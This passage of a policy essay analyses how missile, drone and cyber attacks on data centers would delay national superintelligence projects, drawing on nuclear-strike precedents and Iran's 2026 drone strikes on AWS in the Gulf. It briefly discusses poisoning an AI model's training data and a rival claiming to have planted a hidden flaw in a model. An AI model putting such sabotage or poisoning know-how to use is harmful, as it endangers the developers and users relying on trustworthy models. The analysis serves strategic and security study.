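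Approximate figures for OpenAI show why the effect is so large. If the United States had three quarters of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research and training was 7 to 9 percent of the American total. Suppose an attack uniformly destroyed 90 percent of American compute. If the government gave OpenAI nine tenths of what was left, OpenAI would have 9 percent of the original total, at least as much as it used for research and training before the attack. Most other users would have almost none.

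A government might not manage this so quickly. It would have to decide which hospital, bank and military systems could keep their chips, move the leading company's software onto unfamiliar machines, and secure dozens of sites against theft. Each month this took would add to the delay caused by the attack.

### The missing penalty for distance

The reallocation depends on dispersed computing because the surviving chips would be in many different places. An attacker would probably destroy the largest sites first, leaving the defender with the smallest and most scattered ones. But the only loss the essay mentions is the tenth of surviving compute that stays with other users, with no efficiency penalty for using the scattered sites together.

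Dispersal could make a large pretraining run substantially less efficient. Nine percent of American compute in late 2026 would be roughly 2.4 million H100-equivalents, or about 46 facilities of 50 megawatts each. If these facilities had to use low-communication training, the extrapolation from Google's experiments suggests they would need 46^0.195, or about 2.1 times, as much compute as a single site for the same run. The leading company would then have the equivalent of about 4 percent of the original American total instead of 9 percent. For a country whose compute triples each year, that is a loss of about eight months' growth.

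The surviving chips would also differ in make and age. The company might leave many of them out of its main run, which would reduce the slowdown caused by distance between sites but also leave fewer chips for the run.

However, 46 facilities are nearly as good as one campus with the same chips for small experiments, reinforcement learning and automated AI research. Because the model omits the penalty, it underestimates the delay before a country could train its next giant AI model after an attack, but it probably only slightly underestimates the delay before the country could resume research.

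### Rebuilding and paying for it

Strikes on data centers have so little effect in the model because new chips keep arriving on schedule. Those chips need buildings with power, which take a long time to provide even in peacetime. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the time needed to get power affects the returns on a new data center more than energy prices or taxes do. A year's delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life.

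A government at war could waive permits, but it would still need transformers, cooling equipment and people to install them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, warns that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturing for key data-center components. China would presumably stop selling them to a country it had just attacked. If that halted all construction for a year, every delay the table gives for destroying installed chips would grow by a year, with the top row rising from seven months to 19.

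The attacker could also slow rebuilding without using more missiles. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that many communities already resent data centers and suggests that a rival could use propaganda to increase opposition to the buildings and to the power and water projects that supply them.

The strike model also makes a doubtful assumption about money. Its results apply to a government that spends whatever is necessary to keep to the original schedule, but according to the same study, an attack would probably discourage private investors and insurers. Investors have begun to notice this risk. After Iranian drones hit cloud data centers in the Gulf, PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) warned that trillions of dollars of planned and existing investment were now more exposed to war.

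Epoch AI estimates that AI compute costs $38 billion per gigawatt, so replacing 90 percent of America's would cost nearly $900 billion. The United States could borrow that much in an emergency, as it has for wars and recessions, but a company whose data centers had just been bombed probably could not. Financing is thus a strong reason to expect longer delays if the government hesitates, but a fairly weak one if it sees the race as a matter of survival.

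### How fast software improves

The three-year limit on late attacks depends mostly on how fast software improves. The model assumes that once AI systems can do AI research, they will find better methods so quickly that a country can reach superintelligence with far fewer chips. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by an author at Redwood Research, gives a median estimate that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automated research at a company that was going as fast as possible.

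At that speed, effective compute would grow tenfold every two months. Destroying 90 percent of the chips would cancel two months of progress and also slow later research, because the company would have fewer chips on which to run experiments and AI researchers. In the strike model, though, losing chips slows research less than proportionally until almost none are left. An attack that only destroys 90 percent of compute therefore slows progress much less than one that also keeps out nearly all new chips.

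The millionfold estimate is one researcher's informed guess about a situation nobody has observed. If progress after automation were much slower, or if new methods could be found only through very large experiments, a country would need more physical chips and an attack could delay it by more than three years. The essay's author accepts this, and claims only that if AI research accelerates itself, states can't prevent superintelligence indefinitely.

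Faster software would also make dispersal easier. A project that needed a tenth as many chips for the same result could use a tenth as many mid-sized facilities, which would be harder to find and cheaper to connect.

### Other models and exercises

The strike model is one person's work, but its code and an interactive version are public, so others can change its assumptions. Its conclusion that attacks delay a project without stopping it agrees with MIRI's, but this is only mild support because both conclusions rest on the assumption that a determined state would keep going after an attack.

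Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, instead uses game theory to treat the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. Such a model can show when a state would prefer attacking to waiting, but the result depends on how much time an attack would gain. A government that expected to gain three months would choose differently from one that expected three years. The scenario exercise that CNAS recommends would also need an estimate of the time gained.

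*AI Sovereignty* offers a qualitative model of two evenly matched countries that build up their own compute and degrade each other's. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, the researchers left two kinds of sabotage for later work, interference with the chip supply and the poisoning of training data. Experiments have found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Spreading the chips over 23 sites would not protect against poisoning, because the sites combine what they learn at every synchronization. A saved copy of the model helps only if it was made before the poisoned data went in.

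## What real strikes show about concentrated and dispersed targets

There are no reports of a state bombing a data center to stop a training run. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs, which aimed to keep a rival from getting a dangerous technology, and Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's cloud data centers in March 2026, which were not meant to stop a training run.

| Target | Sites that mattered | What the attacker knew | What it destroyed | Recovery |
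|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | One | The location of a reactor France had sold openly | The reactor | Never rebuilt, but a larger secret program followed |
| Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2007 | One known | The location of a secret site | The reactor | No known rebuilding |
| Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | At least three | The locations of the main plants | Much of Iran's enrichment capacity | Estimates ran from months to years |
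| Amazon's Gulf data centers, 2026 | Two regions, each with several sites | Enough to hit two buildings and land a drone near a third | Power supply, parts of buildings, some customers' data | Incomplete after seven months |

Four cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and a complete list would not be much longer. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 brief by the proliferation scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts arguably three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure: Osirak, al-Kibar and the sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43. She leaves out strikes on nuclear sites during wider wars. The cases are also unrepresentative, because attackers have chosen countries suspected of starting work on a bomb over countries about to finish one.

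### One reactor in Iraq

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq the research reactor that became known as Osirak. Iraq had wanted a different type, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor before it started operating. The attack took less than two minutes and caused no Israeli casualties, according to Reiter (2005) in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*.

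Israel didn't have to search for the target, because French technicians worked there and international inspectors visited. It also tried covert sabotage before bombing, which is the order proposed in the MAIM ladder. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse and damaged the reactor cores waiting to go to Iraq. Even a single, well-known target can survive a raid, as this one did in 1980, when Iran attacked it with much less success.

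The Israeli raid clearly destroyed the reactor. Historians disagree about whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor can make, or highly enriched uranium, which is made by concentrating a rare form of uranium. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium the Osirak reactor could have made each year. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram, Iraq 2, France 4 and Israel 8. The most compact type of bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so by these estimates, making enough for one bomb would have taken between eight months and five years. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely.

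Reiter argues that Iraq could not have made even these amounts without being noticed. Diverting enough for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French staff. It would also have used extra fuel, and France, the only supplier, could have cut that off.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's the best opposing argument. Tamsett points out that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq had also not solved several weapon design problems by then, so it would have had no bomb in 1991 even without the raid.

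Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and finds that the raid had mixed effects. In her account, it triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. A decade later, Iraq was still on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Reiter dates Iraq's intentions earlier, to December 1979, when he says Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a weapon. If a serious program was already under way before the raid, the raid can have caused less of the later effort.

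In *The Osirak Fallacy*, Betts (2006) goes further than either of them. He finds no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program and suggests it may have sped the program up. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems the safest because it explains both why Iraq's effort grew and why Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. All these accounts depend on guesses about what Iraq would have done without the raid. Some also rely on memoirs by Iraqi scientists, including Khidhir Hamza, whom former colleagues and weapons inspectors accused of exaggerating.

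### How Iraq dispersed its program

Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for a new reactor, but France declined to build it. Iraq turned to a secret program instead, which by Reiter's figures grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and eventually put him in charge.

The new program was also more varied. Saddam told his scientists to try several methods of enriching uranium at once, according to USC Dornsife. Soviet intelligence taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse industrial sites, hide sources of heat from reconnaissance, and build walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the program continued elsewhere.

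An American-led coalition bombed Iraq's nuclear program in 1991, with much poorer results than in 1981. The program ended because Iraq lost the war and had to admit inspectors with orders to destroy what remained. HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak* argues that Saddam would have had a nuclear bomb without those inspectors.

Dispersal therefore seems to have protected Iraq's program from bombs fairly well. It is harder to tell whether dispersal also slowed the program. Braut-Hegghammer describes gross inefficiencies, but the unfamiliar technology, the secrecy or the dictatorship could also have caused them.

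### A secret reactor in Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared away the wreckage and put up another building on the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

Unlike Osirak, al-Kibar was secret, and secrecy was its main protection. Once Israel found it, a single raid destroyed the reactor. HuffPost notes that the raid may not have destroyed every vital part of the program, but Syria is not known to have tried again.

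Syria and Iraq may have responded differently because they had different levels of nuclear infrastructure and expertise. In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country with very little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive or fail to find a supplier. A country that has mastered the whole process can replace its losses faster, and may decide it needs a weapon to prevent another attack. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis. Syria supports it only weakly, because a civil war began there less than four years after the raid.

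If the hypothesis is right, the United States and China are poor targets for this kind of attack, because both have many trained engineers and already know how to build frontier models.

### Several known sites in Iran

Betts warned in 2006 that a strike on one reactor was no model for attacking Iran, whose program was probably extensive, concealed and protected. By 2025 Iran had enrichment plants at Natanz and inside a mountain at Fordow, and facilities at Isfahan for processing uranium and storing it in tunnels. Inspectors had visited all three sites for years, so the locations were known.

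Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. On June 22, American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The IAEA reported that the attacks had destroyed an above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and the site's electricity supply. It warned that the sudden loss of power might have damaged the underground centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, expected very significant damage at Fordow because centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration.

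American officials disagreed about how long the delay would be. The Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months in a preliminary report that leaked within days. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Some of these estimates are compatible, because a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it has rebuilt a whole industry.

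The most important uncertainty was about Iran's enriched uranium, which Iran could move. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could not account for the stockpile in the months that followed. Meanwhile, satellite images showed construction continuing inside another mountain near Natanz.

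The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, striking command centers, air defenses and missile sites across several cities, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. The new war makes it impossible to know how quickly Iran's nuclear program would have recovered if left alone.

Spreading the work over three known sites did not prevent attacks on any of them, although burial may have limited the damage. This fits the earlier estimate that two or three giant campuses would be little safer than one. A dispersed AI project would be more likely to survive if the attacker did not know where most of it was, as seems to have been the case with the uranium.

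### Drones against Amazon's cloud

Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, 2026, its drones damaged three facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, citing the Uptime Institute, which studies data-center reliability. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

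AWS divides its data centers into 39 regions. Each region contains at least three "availability zones," which are separate groups of data centers no more than 100 kilometers apart, linked by very fast connections. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to keep the region working.

AWS said drones directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), in two of the three zones that make up its region there, and another drone landed close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Backup generators couldn't power the first site because the fire department shut them off along with the main supply, according to an AWS update quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

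An internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider gives a slightly different account, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, with one direct hit in Dubai and one indirect hit that started a small fire. In the building hit directly, 14 racks of rentable servers were out of action, five other racks were affected, water got in and the cooling failed. If those figures are right, the drone disabled far more equipment than it destroyed. That counts against relying on a building to protect its chips, but it also suggests that the owner might be able to salvage many of them.

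The failures affected the basic services that customers rent, including virtual servers (EC2), file storage (S3) and databases (DynamoDB and RDS). They also affected the control panel that customers use to manage these services. AWS prioritized restoring S3 and DynamoDB because many of its other services depend on them.

### How much the spare sites could absorb

The third zone in the UAE kept running, but damage elsewhere disrupted some of its services. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame. He says Amazon can easily cope with losing one data center, because others in the zone take over its work, but losing several can leave too little capacity.

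The same arithmetic applies to whole zones. Suppose a region has three equal zones, each using two thirds of its capacity. If one fails, the other two have just enough room for its work. If two fail, the last can handle only half of the region's work.

By the end of April, AWS was telling customers to move everything they could out of the UAE region, though some programs there still worked normally. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April after further attacks, which took the whole region offline. AWS later said the damage exceeded what its system of spare sites could withstand. Zones within 100 kilometers of each other protect well against a fire or a broken generator, but an enemy can easily reach all of them in the same campaign.

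Customers relied on other regions to recover. The ride-hailing company Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its service was fully restored, according to Centrum.cz. By September most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy, according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

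In the first days, the Associated Press called the disruption localized and limited. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), written in April, described widespread regional and global disruption. The AP's description fits AWS as a company, which kept dozens of regions running, while Christian's is closer to the experience of customers who hosted everything in the Gulf.

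### Seven months of repairs

AWS warned in March that recovery would be slow, and at the end of April it expected several more months of disruption. On September 15 it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in March. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

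The war slowed the repairs. Bahrain came under attack more than once, and the Strait of Hormuz was still closed at the end of April, which made it harder and more expensive to import heavy electrical and cooling equipment. The case is therefore weak evidence of how fast a company could repair a data center after a single strike in a country with open ports. It is more relevant to repeated attacks, and it supports the doubts about the strike model's assumption that new chips would go into service on schedule.

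The weapons were also cheaper than those in the usual argument about MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that data centers can't stop hypersonic missiles, but Iran did this damage with drones. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) casts doubt on whether reinforced buildings, jamming and air defenses would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones, which could also hit the power supply.

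### Cloud services and training runs

AWS's experience doesn't apply directly to AI training, because a cloud region runs thousands of separate jobs for different customers. A bank whose servers are in a working zone can keep operating even if other zones fail. A synchronized training run is more fragile in this respect, because losing one site can leave all the others idle.

Training is less vulnerable in other respects. A bank's customers notice within minutes if its app stops working, as Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's did during the outage, but a 100-day training run that stops for two days finishes in 102. Training also doesn't particularly need to be near anyone, whereas Brookings notes that services that respond to users in real time work better near them.

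Some customers permanently lost records because their only copies were in Bahrain or the ruined UAE zone. A data-parallel training run, by contrast, keeps a copy of the model at every site, so it could lose two of three sites and continue from the third if that site also had the training data and working control software.

But a frontier project would find it much harder to move its work elsewhere. Careem could restart overnight because it needed only a tiny share of Amazon's computers. If all 39 AWS regions were the same size, the two damaged ones would be about 5 percent of the total, and the rest could probably find room for their customers. A project using most of a country's best chips has no such spare capacity to move to.

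The lesson about shared services does apply to dispersed training. A zone that no drone had hit still had problems because of damage elsewhere in its region. Similarly, a training project with 23 sites could fail if it lost the one program that coordinates them.

### Plans for dispersal in the Gulf

The strikes led at least one government to reconsider building a giant campus. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI complex on a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it will now probably become a network of data centers across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). Officials are also considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains.

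The plan isn't final. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. The first gigawatt is still due to be built at the original site, with extra protection, so the change would mainly affect the other four.

Secrecy had already failed there. In April Iran released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location, near an air base that hosts American troops, had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters. Companies still see some value in hiding smaller sites. Oracle is adding data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but an executive told The National that it won't reveal where they all are because it doesn't want "bad actors" to find them (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

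Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite Iran's attacks and much higher insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Like Iraq after 1981, the UAE seems to be responding to an attack by changing where it builds. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the UAE mainly wants to protect a business, whereas Iraq wanted to hide a weapon.

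### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Osirak is most useful as a comparison for supply problems. Iraq had a backer willing to help pay for a new reactor, but it had no supplier. A country that lost its data centers and could not buy more advanced chips would have a similar problem, no matter how many engineers it had.

For most developers, though, replacing lost equipment would be easier than it was for Iraq. Factories make AI chips by the million, and chips of the same model are interchangeable. A developer can truck them to another building or rent someone else's. Brookings notes that some Nvidia chips are portable enough to smuggle, although a few designs, such as Cerebras's very large chips, are much harder to move. A reactor, by contrast, can't be moved. Centrifuges are in between, since a country can make them in quantity and move them, but they need a specialized plant and nobody rents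 them out.

A data center's heat is harder to hide than an enrichment plant's. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a 50-megawatt facility must continuously remove about 50 megawatts of it. The Iraqis learned to conceal sources of heat at their factories, but a data center will overheat if its operators hide the cooling equipment too well. They can more easily disguise the site as an ordinary data center than conceal that it exists.

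Another difference is that foreign inspectors visited Osirak but do not routinely visit AI data centers. After the raid, Iraq's weapons work moved to places inspectors didn't know about, which Reiter counts among the raid's main drawbacks. An attack on a data center would sacrifice less monitoring, but the attacker could still lose what it learns from satellites if the chips moved from a giant campus to ordinary buildings.

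Unfinished work is also more useful in AI than in a nuclear weapons program. A half-trained model already works, though less well than its developer hoped, while a country with half the plutonium it needs for a bomb can't build one.

The greatest difference between a model and Iran's uranium is that a model can be copied. Iran had no duplicate of its 440 kilograms of uranium, so a bomb that destroyed the stockpile would undo years of enrichment. Destroying a data center leaves copies of the model stored elsewhere intact, and even a model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive.

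## How dispersal changes the case for deterrence

A government that has dispersed its chips can lose several sites and still finish training its model. Strategists disagree about how much that weakens deterrence, because they disagree about what threats to strike data centers have to achieve. Only a few people have taken part in the debate, some of them on more than one side, and none has tested the arguments against a real attempt to deter an AI project.

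### How reliable sabotage has to be

Wildeford and his co-author, Oscar Delaney, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A leader considering a nuclear attack can be almost certain of devastating retaliation, but one considering a bid for superintelligence can't be nearly as sure that sabotage would stop it. Developers can rebuild data centers, move a training run elsewhere or train across many sites. The target may therefore gamble that sabotage will fail, and the attacker may decide that an uncertain result isn't worth the risk of a war.

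Delaney later reviewed the debate on his own in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He answers the point about dispersal by observing that compute is "currently very centralized" and relatively easy to destroy. He adds that defending it would take a lot of time, effort and money, which might let China catch up.

The first part of that answer will become less true as companies connect more campuses. The second depends on when a government starts dispersing. In Epoch AI's 23-site plan, dispersal adds about five days to a 100-day run, but that excludes the time needed to lay 4,800 kilometers of fiber and build the sites. A government might lose years if it began this work in a crisis, but would lose very little if its companies had already done it.

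Delaney also estimates the chance that MAIM will really slow AI development, by multiplying three probabilities:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If both of those happen, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

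The product is about 25 percent. Dispersal has no obvious effect on the first probability, but it should lower the other two. Destroying five of 23 equal sites would delay a run by about two weeks, far short of six months, and a government that expected such a short delay would have less reason to back down. If the second and third probabilities each fell to 40 percent, the product would be 11 percent. The 40 percent is only an example, and Delaney's figures are one person's judgment, but the calculation shows that a moderate loss of effectiveness can more than halve the chance that MAIM works.

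### Slowing a rival without stopping it

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, doubt that MAIM would deter even concentrated projects. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they argue that a state that gives in to a threat loses its AI program, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope the attack doesn't come.

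Suppose a project costs a tenth of what superintelligence would be worth to the government building it. The attempt is worthwhile on average unless the rival has more than a 90 percent chance of stopping it. If dispersal cuts that chance to 50 percent, the expected gain is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 times the value of success. To deter the project, the rival would have to threaten another loss at least that large.

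Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, respond in AI Frontiers that deterrence can be useful even if the project goes ahead. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. It may also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as fully automated AI research. And if it hardens its data centers while refusing inspections and negotiations, it reveals hostile intentions, which its rivals can cite to justify stronger measures.

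The argument about cost is weaker for dispersal than for burial, because fast fiber would add less than 2 percent to the cost of a project like the one Epoch AI describes. Dispersal would cost a state with slow links much more, since it might need 50 to 110 percent more compute. The threat of strikes would therefore considerably slow a state with few chips and slow links, but would hardly slow one with many chips and fast links.

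### If companies disperse to get electricity

Companies that disperse training because of power shortages pay most of the cost for commercial reasons. Guarding against a foreign threat would add only the cost of things they would not otherwise build, such as a second fiber route or spare coordinating machines.

Commercial dispersal also makes a rival's intentions harder to judge. For example, an intelligence agency might think there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is secretly bidding for dominance, and a 90 percent chance that a state making such a bid would disperse its chips. The agency then discovers that the rival has dispersed its chips.

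| Chance that a state not making a bid would disperse | Chance of a bid, after the discovery |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 82 percent |
| 60 percent | 27 percent |

The top row describes a world in which states disperse chips almost solely for protection. In the bottom row, companies often disperse them to get electricity, so the agency learns very little from the discovery. The percentages are invented, but the difference between the rows doesn't depend much on the exact values.

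The agency could look for features that a power shortage doesn't explain, such as tunnels, air defenses and secret sites. These can also have innocent explanations. The UAE, for example, is considering underground buildings and air defenses for its AI complex because Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about intentions still has some force when a state refuses all inspections. But a government that applied it to dispersal alone could end up threatening a rival whose companies were merely short of electricity.

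### Striking many sites in a nuclear-armed state

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He doesn't support this with a count of weapons, and the argument would be weak against a threat to one or two campuses. Dispersal makes it more persuasive because, by the earlier rough estimate, an attacker would have to hit about 250 sites to destroy 90 percent of American AI compute.

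An attack on that scale could easily lead to nuclear war. A government that saw dozens of long-range missiles approaching might not know whether they carried nuclear warheads. Many of the targets would also serve the armed forces. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) points out that the Pentagon's cloud and command networks use the same commercial power and servers as private industry. A rival trying only to interrupt a training run might damage military communications, and American leaders might reasonably conclude that a general war had begun.

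Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have given similar warnings and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, which they cite as evidence that a threat can deter without a precise red line. This is a fair reply to critics who demand exact red lines, but it also counts against MAIM, because the warnings seem to have discouraged the kind of sabotage that MAIM requires.

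Dispersal lets an attacker start small. Destroying one 50-megawatt facility might do less damage than destroying a campus and still show that the attacker was serious. Delaney argues that gradual escalation can reveal a state's red lines and leave time to negotiate. But the victim would also have time to move or hide its other chips.

Dispersal may make a strike less likely but more destructive if it happens. If dispersal reduced the chance of a strike from 20 to 5 percent but made the resulting war four times as deadly, the expected number of deaths would stay the same. No one has good estimates of either effect.

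The years when a state is still dispersing its chips could be especially dangerous, because its rivals know that attacking will get harder. RAND saw a similar urge to act early in six tabletop exercises in 2025, according to Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. Players acted as senior American officials who learned that a new Chinese AI system was rapidly closing the security holes that American spies relied on. Many wanted to sabotage the system before they lost access, although they knew little about what it could do. The exercises are weak evidence about real leaders, since the players were Americans in an invented crisis, but they are a reason to doubt that poor intelligence would make leaders cautious.

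### Poor visibility and the decision to attack

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries that states could misjudge a rival's progress in two ways. A state might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or it might overlook a new method that needed few chips, and find out too late that its rival had superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 by releasing R1, a strong model that had cost much less than American ones.

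Chips and data centers are therefore imperfect signs of progress, and Arnold wants intelligence agencies to track algorithms, model designs, data efficiency, talent and energy as well. He expects development to be spread over many laboratories and worksites, each of which needs watching. Spreading one training run over many data centers is a different kind of dispersal, and the two together would make monitoring harder than either would alone. He also fears that spying could increase tension, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its methods.

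A simple calculation shows how dispersal affects the decision. Let p be the probability that a rival is close to superintelligence, s the chance that an attack would stop it, L the loss from being dominated and W the cost of the war. Attacking makes sense if

p × s × L > W

If domination would be five times as bad as the war and an attack would certainly work, a state should attack once p, the probability of domination without an attack, exceeds 20 percent. If dispersal lowers s, the probability that an attack works, to 50 percent, p must exceed 40 percent. The attacker therefore needs stronger evidence, and dispersal makes that evidence harder to get. This should prevent some mistaken attacks, but also some that MAIM's supporters would consider justified. A state that expects its rivals to hold back in such cases has less reason to be deterred.

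Arnold worries more that fear could override such calculations. Each side may try to strike first because it thinks the other is about to strike. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Mazarr, warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, whether or not anybody adopts MAIM. They also expect automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. They are right that states may consider sabotage even if no strategist recommends it, but that doesn't show that a policy based on watching rivals will work when the rivals are hard to watch. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had suggested AI-assisted verification for a future with less centralized AI, but Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

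### What the sites still have in common

Spare sites protect a project well against unrelated failures, but an enemy can cause many failures at once. The commentator flyingpenguin makes this point about the Amazon strikes in a blog post, *Datacenters Are America's National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*. Sites hundreds of kilometers apart may run the same control software, accept the same administrators' credentials and depend on the same network operator, so a flaw in any of these could affect the whole project.

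Dispersed sites may also depend on the same few experts. Delaney's list of possible hostile actions includes assassinating leading AI researchers, and moving chips to more buildings does not protect those researchers.

Dispersal also does not help if an enemy has tampered with equipment that every site uses. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that Chinese components could carry hidden means of spying or sabotage into American data centers, and that replacing the suppliers would take years. Buying from several manufacturers would limit the damage from one compromised component, but mixed hardware is harder to use efficiently in a single training run.

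Data-parallel training creates another problem by putting a full copy of the model at every site. If each site has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its copy to a thief, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21 percent

for 23 sites and about 73 percent for 130. Small rented facilities may be harder to guard than a large campus, which would make the risk higher still. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* considers theft prevention and secure hardware supply chains underfunded even for ordinary AI data centers, and recommends a security standard that becomes stricter in stages.

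Theft could make a strike less likely, because a rival that has stolen the model is no longer so far behind. For that reason, a commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's post regards theft as arguably a form of sabotage. The rival would still need enough chips to use the model well, and Delaney thinks China might not have them. A government that disperses its chips to avoid a missile strike may therefore lose some of its lead to theft.

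### Where the threats would move

If dispersal made missile strikes unattractive, a rival could turn to other measures:

| Measure | Effect of dispersal | Drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles or drones against data centers | Many more targets to find and hit | Risk of nuclear war |
| Cyber sabotage | Small if the sites share software and credentials | The developer can repair the damage and return to a saved copy |
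| Cutting off new chips | Makes the shortage worse if slow links waste compute | Slow, and may harm the attacker's own supply |
| Nuclear explosion high above the country | Small, because it damages electronics over a wide area | It is a nuclear attack |
| Threats to ports, power grids or other companies | None | May start a wider war |

Cyber sabotage is the most likely substitute, since states already hack each other routinely. Hendrycks has said he wants the ability to mount cyberattacks on data centers as a deterrent, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Delaney suggests that China could merely claim to have put a hidden flaw in an American model, and the claim might make the American military afraid to use it. A developer with 23 sites would have more places to check before it could dismiss the claim.

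Secrecy weakens sabotage as a deterrent, though. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because fear of sabotage deters by itself. But a government can't give in to a demand if it doesn't know who is making it, and it may blame the wrong state. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* games, players faced a Chinese influence campaign that ended in physical attacks on American AI infrastructure, and they struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond.

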